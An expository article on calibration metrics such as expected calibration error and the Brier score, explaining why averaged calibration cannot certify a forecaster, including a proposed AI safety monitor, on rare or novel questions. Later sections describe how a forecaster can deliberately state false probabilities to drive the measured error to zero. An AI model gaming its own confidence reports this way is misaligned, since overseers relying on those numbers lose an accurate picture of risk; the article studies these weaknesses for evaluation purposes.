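# Why average calibration metrics cannot certify trustworthiness on rare, novel questions

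## What does it mean for a forecaster to be calibrated?

A forecaster, whether a person or a computer program, is calibrated when the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Evaluators usually test this by collecting many forecasts with known outcomes and averaging the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. Common questions dominate this average because they supply most of the forecasts. Suppose a system for judging whether laboratory experiments are dangerous has scored well on ten thousand routine proposals. A user then submits a proposal that resembles none of them, where a mistake could kill people, and the system returns a 1% probability of harm. The good score measures performance on the routine proposals, and it is unclear how much reason it gives anyone to believe the 1%.

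The problem bears directly on Scientist AI, a system that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would estimate the probability of statements about the world without having goals of its own, and block other AI systems' actions when the estimated probability of harm is too high. In a later formal treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that such a system needs measures "beyond simply average calibration" because they are particularly concerned about confident falsehoods.

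### Calibration and its error

Write X for everything the forecaster receives about a case, such as the text of a question or a patient's record. Write Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A probability forecaster is then a function f that turns X into a number between 0 and 1. By the definition that Gopalan and Hu (2025) use in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, it is perfectly calibrated if

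E[Y | f(X) = v] = v, for every value v that the forecaster uses.

The left side is the average of Y among the cases that received the number v. Since Y is always 0 or 1, that average is the fraction of those cases in which the event happened. For classifiers and language models, the event is often "the model's answer is correct", and f(X) is then the model's confidence in its answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The average always covers a particular mix of questions, the test distribution, from which the evaluators draw their test set.

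A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) draw a hypothetical curve on which events forecast at 0.5 happen 57% of the time, so the forecasts there are somewhat too low. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many forecasts each point represents, so a point based on five forecasts looks the same as one based on five thousand.

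Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = E[ |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ].

For each case, expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance between the probability the forecaster gave and how often the event happens among all cases given that probability. It then averages this distance over all cases, so probabilities that the forecaster uses often count for more. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and an ECE of 0.05 means that stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies by five percentage points on average.

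Nobody can compute this quantity exactly from a finite test set when the forecaster's output is continuous. A program that outputs 0.7013 once may never output it again, and one case cannot reveal a frequency. Evaluators therefore sort the forecasts into bins of nearby values and compute

binned ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |oₖ − eₖ|,

where n is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in bin k, oₖ the fraction of events that happened in that bin, and eₖ the mean forecast there. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error" for this version, because it comes from a sample.

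A small example shows the arithmetic. A forecaster gives the probability of rain on twenty days: 0.1 on six days, 0.2 on four, 0.4 on two, 0.5 on one, 0.6 on two, 0.8 on two and 0.9 on three. It rains on one of the 0.1 days, one of the 0.2 days, one of the 0.4 days, the single 0.5 day, one of the 0.6 days, one of the 0.8 days and all three 0.9 days. With three bins of equal width:

| Bin | Days | Mean forecast | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of days |
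|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 5 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 5 | 0.86 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to a binned ECE of 0.07. The largest gap, 0.10, is the maximum calibration error, a measure that Naeini and colleagues introduced alongside ECE. If each distinct forecast had its own bin, the same twenty days would give an ECE of 0.12, so the result depends on the choice of bins as well as on the forecasts.

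### The frequency for a number and the probability for a case

Calibration requires a forecast to equal E[Y | f(X)], the frequency of the event among cases that received the same forecast. Someone deciding about one case wants P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the event given everything the forecaster received about that case. The two are equal for every such case only when cases with the same forecast have the same underlying probability. A forecaster that gives the same forecast to cases with different probabilities can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about the probability of each one.

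*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates this with a program that estimates cancer risk. Exactly 60% of the patients to whom it assigns 0.6 have cancer, so it is calibrated. But everyone in one half of that group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. The program's estimate would then be 40 points too low for the first half and 40 points too high for the second, while its calibration error would be zero. A doctor who treats every patient with an estimated risk above 50% would treat them all, including the half whose risk is 20%.

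A calibrated classifier can be highly accurate and still state the wrong probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct one that makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions but states the wrong probability for every input. Its decisions are optimal because the stated and true probabilities always fall on the same side of the decision threshold, however far apart they are. They also find that stated and true probabilities are confused in the machine learning literature, partly because the vocabulary is ambiguous and partly because some plain-English definitions of calibration are incorrect.

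Gopalan and Hu note that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because each number is how often it rains over a different set of days. An observer cannot tell directly from the data which forecast is closer to the probability for that day, because the data show only whether it rained.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, doubted that a single day has a "true" probability, and saw it as an advantage of calibration that the concept doesn't require one. The cancer example doesn't require one either. It requires only that a fuller description of the patients would split them into groups with different frequencies, and P(Y = 1 | X = x) can be read as the frequency among all cases that fit the description x. This reading is harder to apply when a question has no near duplicates, because any probability for it then rests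 largely on assumptions about how the question relates to others.

### Scoring rules and a short history

The measurement of probability forecasts began with the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau might play to the scoring system and forecast something other than what they expected. The remedy was a score that takes the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average of (f(X) − Y)², and lower is better. The twenty rain forecasts above score 0.181. (Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the result, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2.)

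The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can never improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use the term in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, because any departure from the honest number makes the expected score worse. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 and states p. The expected Brier score is

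0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is smallest at p = 0.7. Claiming certainty raises it from 0.21 to 0.30. If the rule used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the honest forecast would expect a penalty of 0.42 and the false claim of certainty only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

ECE gives no comparable protection, because a forecaster that always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, has an ECE of zero. But the same Brier score can mean different things, whereas zero calibration error has a fixed meaning, which helps explain why people want a separate measure of calibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues observe that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from ideal forecasts of something inherently unpredictable or from poor forecasts of something quite predictable.

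Brier had already compared forecasts with frequencies, in a table that sorted 85 rain forecasts into five ranges of stated probability. In 1977 the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Dawid gave the familiar definition in 1982: of the events that a forecaster calls 30% likely, 30% should occur in the long run. He also proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns the outcome after each forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Real forecasters often turn out not to be, which Dawid saw as a serious difficulty for the theory that being rational means obeying those laws. His proof also implies that a forecaster's belief in its own calibration is poor evidence that it is calibrated.

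Naeini and colleagues brought ECE into machine learning in 2015, when they used it, with ten bins, to compare methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities. Two years later, Guo and colleagues used it as their main measure in a study of neural networks and found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer network from 1998 but much less well calibrated, with an average confidence far above its accuracy. Gopalan and Hu call ECE arguably the most popular measure of calibration error.

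*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that language models are overconfident on average, meaning that their confidence exceeds their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and ranked their calibration by Brier score. The most accurate model did not rank first. However, the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, so the ranking does not measure calibration alone.

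### Rare classes, novel questions and certification

A rare class is a kind of question that makes up a very small share of the test distribution. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated for the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. These patients are so few that they hardly affect the model's overall calibration score, yet nobody should use the model to make decisions about them. An evaluator who suspects this problem can find more such patients, although the evidence is scarce and may be expensive to collect.

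A novel question is unlike anything in the training or test data, so no tested class can stand in for it. A question can be difficult or unanswered without being novel in this sense. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability of success for each. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities helped to separate successes from failures, since a randomly chosen success had a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. (This result measures ranking, and halving every probability would leave it unchanged but alter the calibration.) Nobody knew the answers to these conjectures beforehand, but the 87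 attempts form a tested class. They provide a track record for judging how far to trust the model's probability for another conjecture picked in the same way, whereas the strange laboratory proposal has no such record.

Certifying a forecaster means using test evidence and explicit assumptions to bound its error at a stated level of confidence. A certificate might read: "With 95% confidence, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency is at most 0.05 for questions of this class, provided that future questions come from the same source as the test questions." A binned ECE of 0.05 is a much weaker statement because it has no confidence level and does not account for the choice of bins. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) treats binned ECE as a tool for comparing models and says it is not a "distribution-free theoretical certificate", meaning a guarantee that would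 hold whatever the distribution of the data. Even a proper certificate does not cover a novel question, because such a question does not come from the same source as the test questions.

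## Why can a forecaster that only knows the base rate pass the test?

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. All the forecasts are the same, so a calibration test makes only one comparison, between 30% and the overall frequency of rain, which is also 30%. In symbols, f(X) = b for every case, where b is the base rate, so

E[Y | f(X) = b] = E[Y] = b,

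and the ECE is zero. Gopalan and Hu observe that a forecaster who gave the true probability for every single day would also be perfectly calibrated, and that calibration by itself does not distinguish the two.

The difference is large for anyone who acts on the forecasts. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, so it again rains on 30% of days overall. A farmer who covers the crops whenever rain is more likely than not would never cover them under the first forecaster, who always says 30%. The farmer would then be wrong on 30% of days, compared with 10% under the second forecaster. A safety system that blocks actions above some probability of harm would be useless with a constant forecast, because it would block either everything or nothing.

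### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score separates these two forecasters, and a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives it by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same cases: the original ones, a corrected set that replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event among the cases that received it, and the constant base rate. Whatever the three scores are,

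B(original) = [B(original) − B(corrected)] − [B(constant) − B(corrected)] + B(constant),

because the extra terms cancel. To work out the brackets, take the nₖ cases that received the forecast eₖ, and let oₖ be the fraction of them in which the event happened. Any number v stated for all of these cases would get an average Brier score of

oₖ(1 − v)² + (1 − oₖ)v² = (v − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The original forecast has v = eₖ, the corrected one v = oₖ and the constant one v = b. The term oₖ(1 − oₖ) is the same for all three and drops out of the differences, which leaves

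Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(eₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

Meteorologists call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE and is zero exactly when ECE is zero, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the event frequency for each forecast value lies from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

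The forecaster who always says 30% has no reliability error and no resolution, and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second forecaster has a resolution of ¼(0.9 − 0.3)² + ¾(0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12, and scores 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. The table also includes the twenty rain forecasts from the previous section and a constant forecast of 45%, the base rate on those days.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
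|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 90% on a quarter of days, 10% on the rest | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| The twenty rain forecasts | 0.0268 | 0.0933 | 0.2475 | 0.1810 | 0.12 |
| Always 45% on the same twenty days | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |

Over the twenty days, the constant forecast has the better ECE but the worse Brier score. A lower Brier score can come entirely from resolution, so it does not by itself mean better calibration. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a cleaner example, in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one is miscalibrated but has a Brier score of 1/16, while one who always says 50% is calibrated but scores 1/4.

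Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two tasks, sorting days into groups and labelling each group with a number. Calibration measures only the accuracy of the labels. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can always restore this accuracy, which they call reliability, but cannot improve resolution, which is how well the groups separate different outcomes. For example, if it always rains on days labelled 75%, the forecaster can change the label to 100%. But a forecaster who gives every day the same number has only one group, and changing its label won't separate wet days from dry ones.

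Even a good resolution may reflect little expertise, because the base rate is often too easy to beat. Siegert applied a similar decomposition to forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had been rising. The resolution term was 0.079 kelvin when measured against the long-run record, but 0.043 kelvin against a simple extrapolation from the previous summer, so nearly half of the apparent skill could be had just by knowing the previous summer's temperature.

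### Errors that cancel within a single forecast

The constant forecaster is an extreme example of a general flaw in ECE. ECE compares each forecast with the average outcome across all the cases that received it, so errors in opposite directions cancel. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a language model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. Suppose the model gets 95% of the capitals and 45% of the citations right, and states 70% confidence for an equal number of each. It is then perfectly calibrated, although its confidence is 25 points too low for capitals and 25 points too high for citations.

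Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure what this cancellation hides. For the Brier score, their grouping loss is

E[ (P(Y = 1 | X) − E[Y | f(X)])² ],

which is the variance of the case-by-case probabilities among cases with the same forecast. By a result of Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, the expected Brier score is the sum of calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Calibration loss is Murphy's reliability term, and irreducible loss is what a forecaster would still incur by stating the true probability for every case. In the cancer example of the previous section, a program assigned 0.6 to patients of whom half certainly had cancer and the other half had a 20% risk. Its calibration loss is zero, its grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.08.

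Nobody observes the true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar forecasts, use a decision tree to split them into regions according to the neural network's internal representation of the input, and compare event frequencies across regions on fresh data. If the frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, there is grouping loss. The method misses variation inside a region, so it can show that a model has grouping loss but cannot rule it out.

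The researchers applied their method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same kinds of object as paintings, toys or tattoos, and recalibration did not reduce it. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but still strongly overconfident on one part of its inputs and underconfident on the rest. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet-1K test images. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic showed no sign of grouping loss on five topics from its training but a clear sign of it on five new ones. Overconfidence and underconfidence thus seem to cancel out more on unfamiliar material, where users have most reason to want a trustworthy probability.

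*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in large language models too, both in predefined groups and in groups found by a decision tree.

Pooling can also hide errors that depend on time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied the confidence of four language models working as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. Averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline based on the step number, which contains no information about how the particular task is going.

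### Calibration without any knowledge

A constant forecaster needs to know the base rate to be calibrated, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster's method involves no randomness, the opponent can choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise, so that every forecast is at least 50 points off. But a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

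Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing Nature's strategy. A forecaster who did know it could round each day's chance of rain to the nearest of a fixed set of values and announce the result, so every strategy Nature could adopt has a good reply. The minimax theorem of game theory, which covers finite games in which players may randomise, then implies that a single strategy does equally well against all of them. Hart's proof shows that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, which means a thousand days for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. Hart also recounts that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true".

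The proof shows only that such a strategy exists, but Hart and other researchers have also found explicit procedures, some of them very simple. These procedures require no meteorology, so a forecaster can build a long, well-calibrated record while knowing nothing about the subject. The forecaster does have to see each outcome before making the next forecast. A program that answers a fixed set of test questions gets no such feedback and could not use these procedures, although it could still pass by stating the base rate.

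Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. They also show how an expert can gain calibration without giving up any expertise. The expert replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast, which keeps the days sorted into the same groups. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the full original calibration error, even if the weather follows no stable pattern.

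### How an honest forecaster can lose to a constant one

On a finite test set, the constant forecaster can get a lower ECE than a better forecaster, though with unlimited data it can only tie. Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, consider n questions whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities states each of them exactly. No two forecasts are equal, so the test compares each one with a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1, and the measured ECE stays near 1/3 however large n is. If a forecaster says 0.5 every time, the test compares 0.5 with the average of all n outcomes. The measured ECE then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and would be about 0.003 with 10,000 questions.

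Binning narrows the gap between the two forecasters' measured errors but doesn't close it. With n questions and m bins, the honest forecaster's measured error is of order √(m/n), while the constant forecaster's is of order 1/√n. For 10,000 questions and twenty bins, the expected errors are roughly 0.014 for the honest forecaster and 0.003 for the constant one. The honest forecaster's measured error is entirely sampling error, because its true ECE is zero.

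Other measures of calibration have the same weakness. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that for ECE and the main alternatives to it, replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. Even a constant forecast slightly off the base rate can score better than an honest forecaster. A developer who selects or trains models for low calibration error may therefore be rewarding vague forecasts. Comparisons between real models are also unstable. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, the more accurate neural networks had lower calibration error with 2,000 bins but higher error with 20.

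A measure is truthful if a forecaster's expected error is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The Brier score is truthful, but it is not a measure of calibration, because a calibrated forecaster's Brier score need not approach zero as the test grows. Hartline and colleagues constructed the first perfectly truthful measure of calibration. Their measure uses a cutoff between 0 and 1 to divide the forecasts into those below it and those at or above it. In each group, the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events that happened is squared. The two squares are added, divided by the square of the total number of cases, and averaged over all possible cutoffs. One component of the expected value is zero for honest forecasts and never negative, and the other is the same for every forecaster, so misreporting cannot lower the expected value.

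This removes the honest forecaster's disadvantage, but it still does not identify a forecaster who always states the base rate. That forecaster is calibrated, so any adequate measure of calibration error must approach zero for them as the test grows. For 10,000 questions drawn at random, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected error on the new measure is about 0.000017 for honest forecasts and 0.000025 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The honest forecasts now correctly score better, but both errors are practically zero.

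Forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go can game a measure in further ways. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, give an example with a sequence in three equal parts: fair coin flips, then events that never happen, then events that always do. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and ends with a small error because the coin flips rarely split evenly. If more than half the flips come up heads, a dishonest forecaster can say 50% for some of the events that are certain not to happen, until exactly half of the events given 50% have happened. These deliberately false forecasts bring the ECE to zero. Gokul and colleagues prove that in this setting no measure can be perfectly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. They also construct measures that come extremely close, where the most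 a forecaster can gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially as the sequence grows.

### Reporting a proper score as well

An evaluator can address much of this by reporting a proper score beside ECE. The constant forecaster scores 0.21 and the other forecaster 0.09, and Murphy's decomposition shows that the constant forecaster has no resolution. This is good practice, but the added number must be a proper score. Comparing a forecaster's Brier score with the score expected if its own probabilities were correct does not meet that requirement. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, in the forecasting platform Metaculus's journal, points out that anyone can get a perfect match by always answering 50%, because both scores are then 0.25.

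The choice of proper score can also affect which of two calibrated forecasters ranks as more informative. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster calibrated by the squared-error measure is also calibrated by the corresponding measure for every bounded proper score. But they construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score and worse on another proper score.

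A proper score also does not separate grouping loss from irreducible loss. The cancer program's Brier score of 0.24 is the same score a program would get if every patient had a 60% risk and no further information could improve that estimate.

Finally, a proper score is also an average over the test cases. No single forecast can have a Brier score above 1, so a type of question that makes up one test case in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average, even if the forecaster is certain and wrong every time. The second forecaster's score of 0.09 is good evidence that it usually separates wet days from dry ones, but weak evidence about a 10% forecast for a kind of day that hardly ever appeared in the test.

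## How far can the reported number be from the true calibration error?

The reported binned ECE can be lower or higher than the true ECE. It is too low when forecasts that err in opposite directions fall in the same bin and their errors cancel out. It is too high because observed frequencies differ from forecasts by chance, even when the forecasts are exactly right. These two errors can partly offset each other, so both may be large even when the reported number looks plausible.

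### Merged forecasts and chance gaps

In a bin that covers forecasts from 0.6 to 0.7, a forecaster might say 62% for half of the cases and 68% for the other half, while the events happen 82% and 48% of the time, respectively. Both forecasts are 20 points off, and ECE would include all of that error. But the bin's mean forecast and observed frequency are both 65%, so the binned ECE includes none of it. Even without binning, ECE misses errors that cancel among cases with the same forecast, and binning also cancels errors between different forecasts.

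With unlimited data, binning is the only source of error left, and it can only lower the reported number. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the true binned ECE never exceeds the ECE, whatever the bins. This is because a bin's gap is the absolute value of its average signed error, which cannot exceed its average absolute error.

Chance works the other way. Suppose a bin holds n cases, each with a true probability of p, and the forecaster correctly says p for all of them. The observed frequency varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Unless n is small, its distribution is close to a normal curve, and a normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

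E|o − p| ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)).

Binned ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in different bins cannot cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 300 questions spread evenly over ten bins, with 30 in each, the expected gap is about 0.03 in the outermost bins and 0.07 in the middle ones. Its expected ECE is therefore about 0.06, although its true calibration error is zero. This chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 0.01 with ten bins takes about 10,000 questions.

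The twenty rain forecasts in the first section had a binned ECE of 0.07 with three bins. If their probabilities had been exactly right, they would have scored about 0.12 on average with the same bins, so the 0.07 is no evidence of miscalibration. An evaluator can estimate the binned ECE that correct forecasts would get on any test set by drawing random outcomes from the forecast probabilities, computing the binned ECE, and repeating this a thousand times. Only a measured value well above most of the simulated ones suggests miscalibration.

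Because chance raises the estimate on average, a measured value also supports an upper bound on the true binned ECE. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with 95% confidence,

true binned ECE ≤ measured binned ECE + √(2 ln 20 / n),

where n is the total number of test questions. The added margin is 0.14 for 300 questions and 0.024 for 10,000. The bound is distribution-free, provided that the evaluator fixes the bins in advance. It is a proper certificate, but only for the binned ECE, and the ECE may be much larger.

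### What simulations show

To measure the net effect of both errors, one needs models whose true calibration error is known. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, built such models by imitating real ones. They took the outputs of neural networks on three image datasets, and fitted one curve to the spread of confidences and another to the accuracy at each confidence. The two curves define an artificial model with a known error. The researchers then generated 1,000 artificial test sets from it and compared the average estimate with the truth. (They used the root-mean-square version of calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than plain ECE does.)

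The usual estimate of calibration error was too high in some settings and too low in others, and adding bins did not always help. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the measure is least reliable for the models a developer wants to identify. Bins with equal numbers of cases did better than the customary bins of equal width. Image classifiers are usually very confident, so with equal widths most cases land in the top bin and the other bins are nearly empty.

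Roelofs and colleagues also asked how large a miscalibration a test could detect if it wrongly flagged only 5% of calibrated models. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

Bias matters more when it differs between models, as it sometimes does, because it can then change their ranking. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) report in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* that both Nixon and colleagues in 2019 and a later study found that changing the number of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated. The experiment by Lu and colleagues in the previous section showed the same kind of reversal. Bias can also affect the choice between recalibration methods, which adjust a model's probabilities after training. Roelofs and colleagues found that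 choosing a method by binned ECE and choosing by their best estimate of the true error gave the same result for only three of ten image classifiers.

### A tiny change that moves ECE from zero to one half

More data and better bins would not remove every difficulty, because ECE itself can change abruptly. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The event always happens when X is between 0.25 and 0.75, and never otherwise. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Now tilt the forecast slightly:

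f(X) = 0.5 + 0.01(X − 0.5),

which runs from 0.495 to 0.505. Hardly any user would care about the difference, but each value of X now has a forecast of its own. ECE therefore compares each forecast with what happens at that one value of X, where the frequency is either 0 or 1, and it jumps from 0 to 0.5. The jump is just as large if the tilt is a million times smaller. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the binned ECE of the tilted forecast is 0.0025.

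The jump occurs because forecasts that are too high and too low cancel among cases given the same number. A slight change to the forecasts can give those cases different numbers, so the errors no longer cancel. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) prove that ECE is discontinuous at a forecaster exactly when its ECE is smaller than the average distance between its forecast and P(Y = 1 | X), the probability for the individual case.

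Discontinuity also makes the binned estimate erratic. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of case. The forecast is slightly below 0.5 for one kind, where the event never happens, and slightly above 0.5 for the other, where it always happens. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5 and separates the two kinds, so the binned ECE is about 0.5. An odd number puts them in the same bin, and the binned ECE is 0. When Chidambaram and colleagues tried every number of bins from 1 to 100 on 1,000 simulated cases, the estimate kept switching between these two values.

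### Why no estimate works for every distribution

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for forecasters with a continuous output, no estimator can give a useful distribution-free upper bound on ECE.

The proof uses a huge but finite list of M cases drawn from the real distribution, each with its outcome already fixed. Since the output is continuous, no two cases on the list have the same forecast. Each forecast therefore has a single outcome, and the ECE over the list is the average distance between forecast and outcome. The evaluator draws n test questions at random from the list. If M is much larger than n², the sample will almost certainly contain no case twice, and the evaluator cannot distinguish it from a sample of the real distribution. A bound that is valid for every distribution must be valid for the list, so it must be at least as large as the average distance between forecast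 and outcome. Because the evaluator cannot tell which source the sample came from, the bound must be just as large for the real distribution.

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average distance is 1/3. A valid 95% bound on this forecaster's ECE will therefore be 1/3 or higher at least 95% of the time, however many questions the test has, even though the true ECE is 0.

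Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that no estimator of ECE is guaranteed to approach the true value for every forecaster and uniformly over all distributions. They also show that if a recalibration method learns from n cases and guarantees a low ECE whatever the distribution, the forecaster it produces must usually give almost all its forecasts from a set of at most n² values, unless the outcomes are nearly certain given X. This rules out such a guarantee for Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve from old probabilities to new ones, and for temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one fitted constant, because both turn a continuous range of values into another continuous range.

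Binning can guarantee a limit on the expected calibration error. If the recalibrated forecast for each of K bins is the observed frequency there, the expected ECE is at most √(K/2n), where n is the number of cases. For ten bins and 10,000 cases, that limit is 0.022. However, the forecasts lose resolution because all the cases in a bin now get the same number.

The theorem means that confidence in the result of Platt or temperature scaling has to rest on an assumption about the data, for instance that event frequencies change smoothly with the forecast. It does not imply that either method works badly on any particular problem. The assumption can be quite weak if the estimate only has to approach the true ECE as the number of questions grows. Chidambaram and colleagues construct an estimate that does this whenever the forecasts, expressed as log-odds, have an almost everywhere continuous density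 both among the cases where the event happens and among those where it does not. However, their theorem does not give the number of questions needed for a given accuracy. Platt scaling can also fail even with unlimited data. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four forecast values in which the best-fitting curve misses the true frequencies, so the result is still miscalibrated.

### Better estimates of the same quantity

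Some repairs keep the target and try to remove the bias. The debiased estimator, which works with squared gaps, subtracts from each bin the amount that chance would be expected to contribute:

Σₖ (nₖ/n) · [ (oₖ − eₖ)² − oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1) ].

If a bin has 30 forecasts of 0.5 and the event happens 18 times, the squared gap is (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01. The estimator subtracts a correction for chance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 29 = 0.0083, which leaves 0.0017. In a well-calibrated bin the result is often negative, so chance errors can cancel across bins.

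No correction of this kind can completely remove the bias in plain ECE. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple case. A forecaster always says 0.5 and the event has an unknown probability θ, so the ECE is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimate based on n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in θ, which is smooth. But |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so no estimate can be right on average for every θ.

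The sweep estimator of Roelofs and colleagues chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two bins of equal numbers of cases and adds more as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. The reasoning is that a fall is probably noise, because a sensible model should not become less accurate as its confidence grows. In the simulations based on real networks, this estimator had the least bias overall, and it agreed with the reference choice of recalibration method for seven of the ten classifiers instead of three. For perfectly calibrated models, though, the debiased estimator was less biased. The better choice therefore depends on how well calibrated the model is, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

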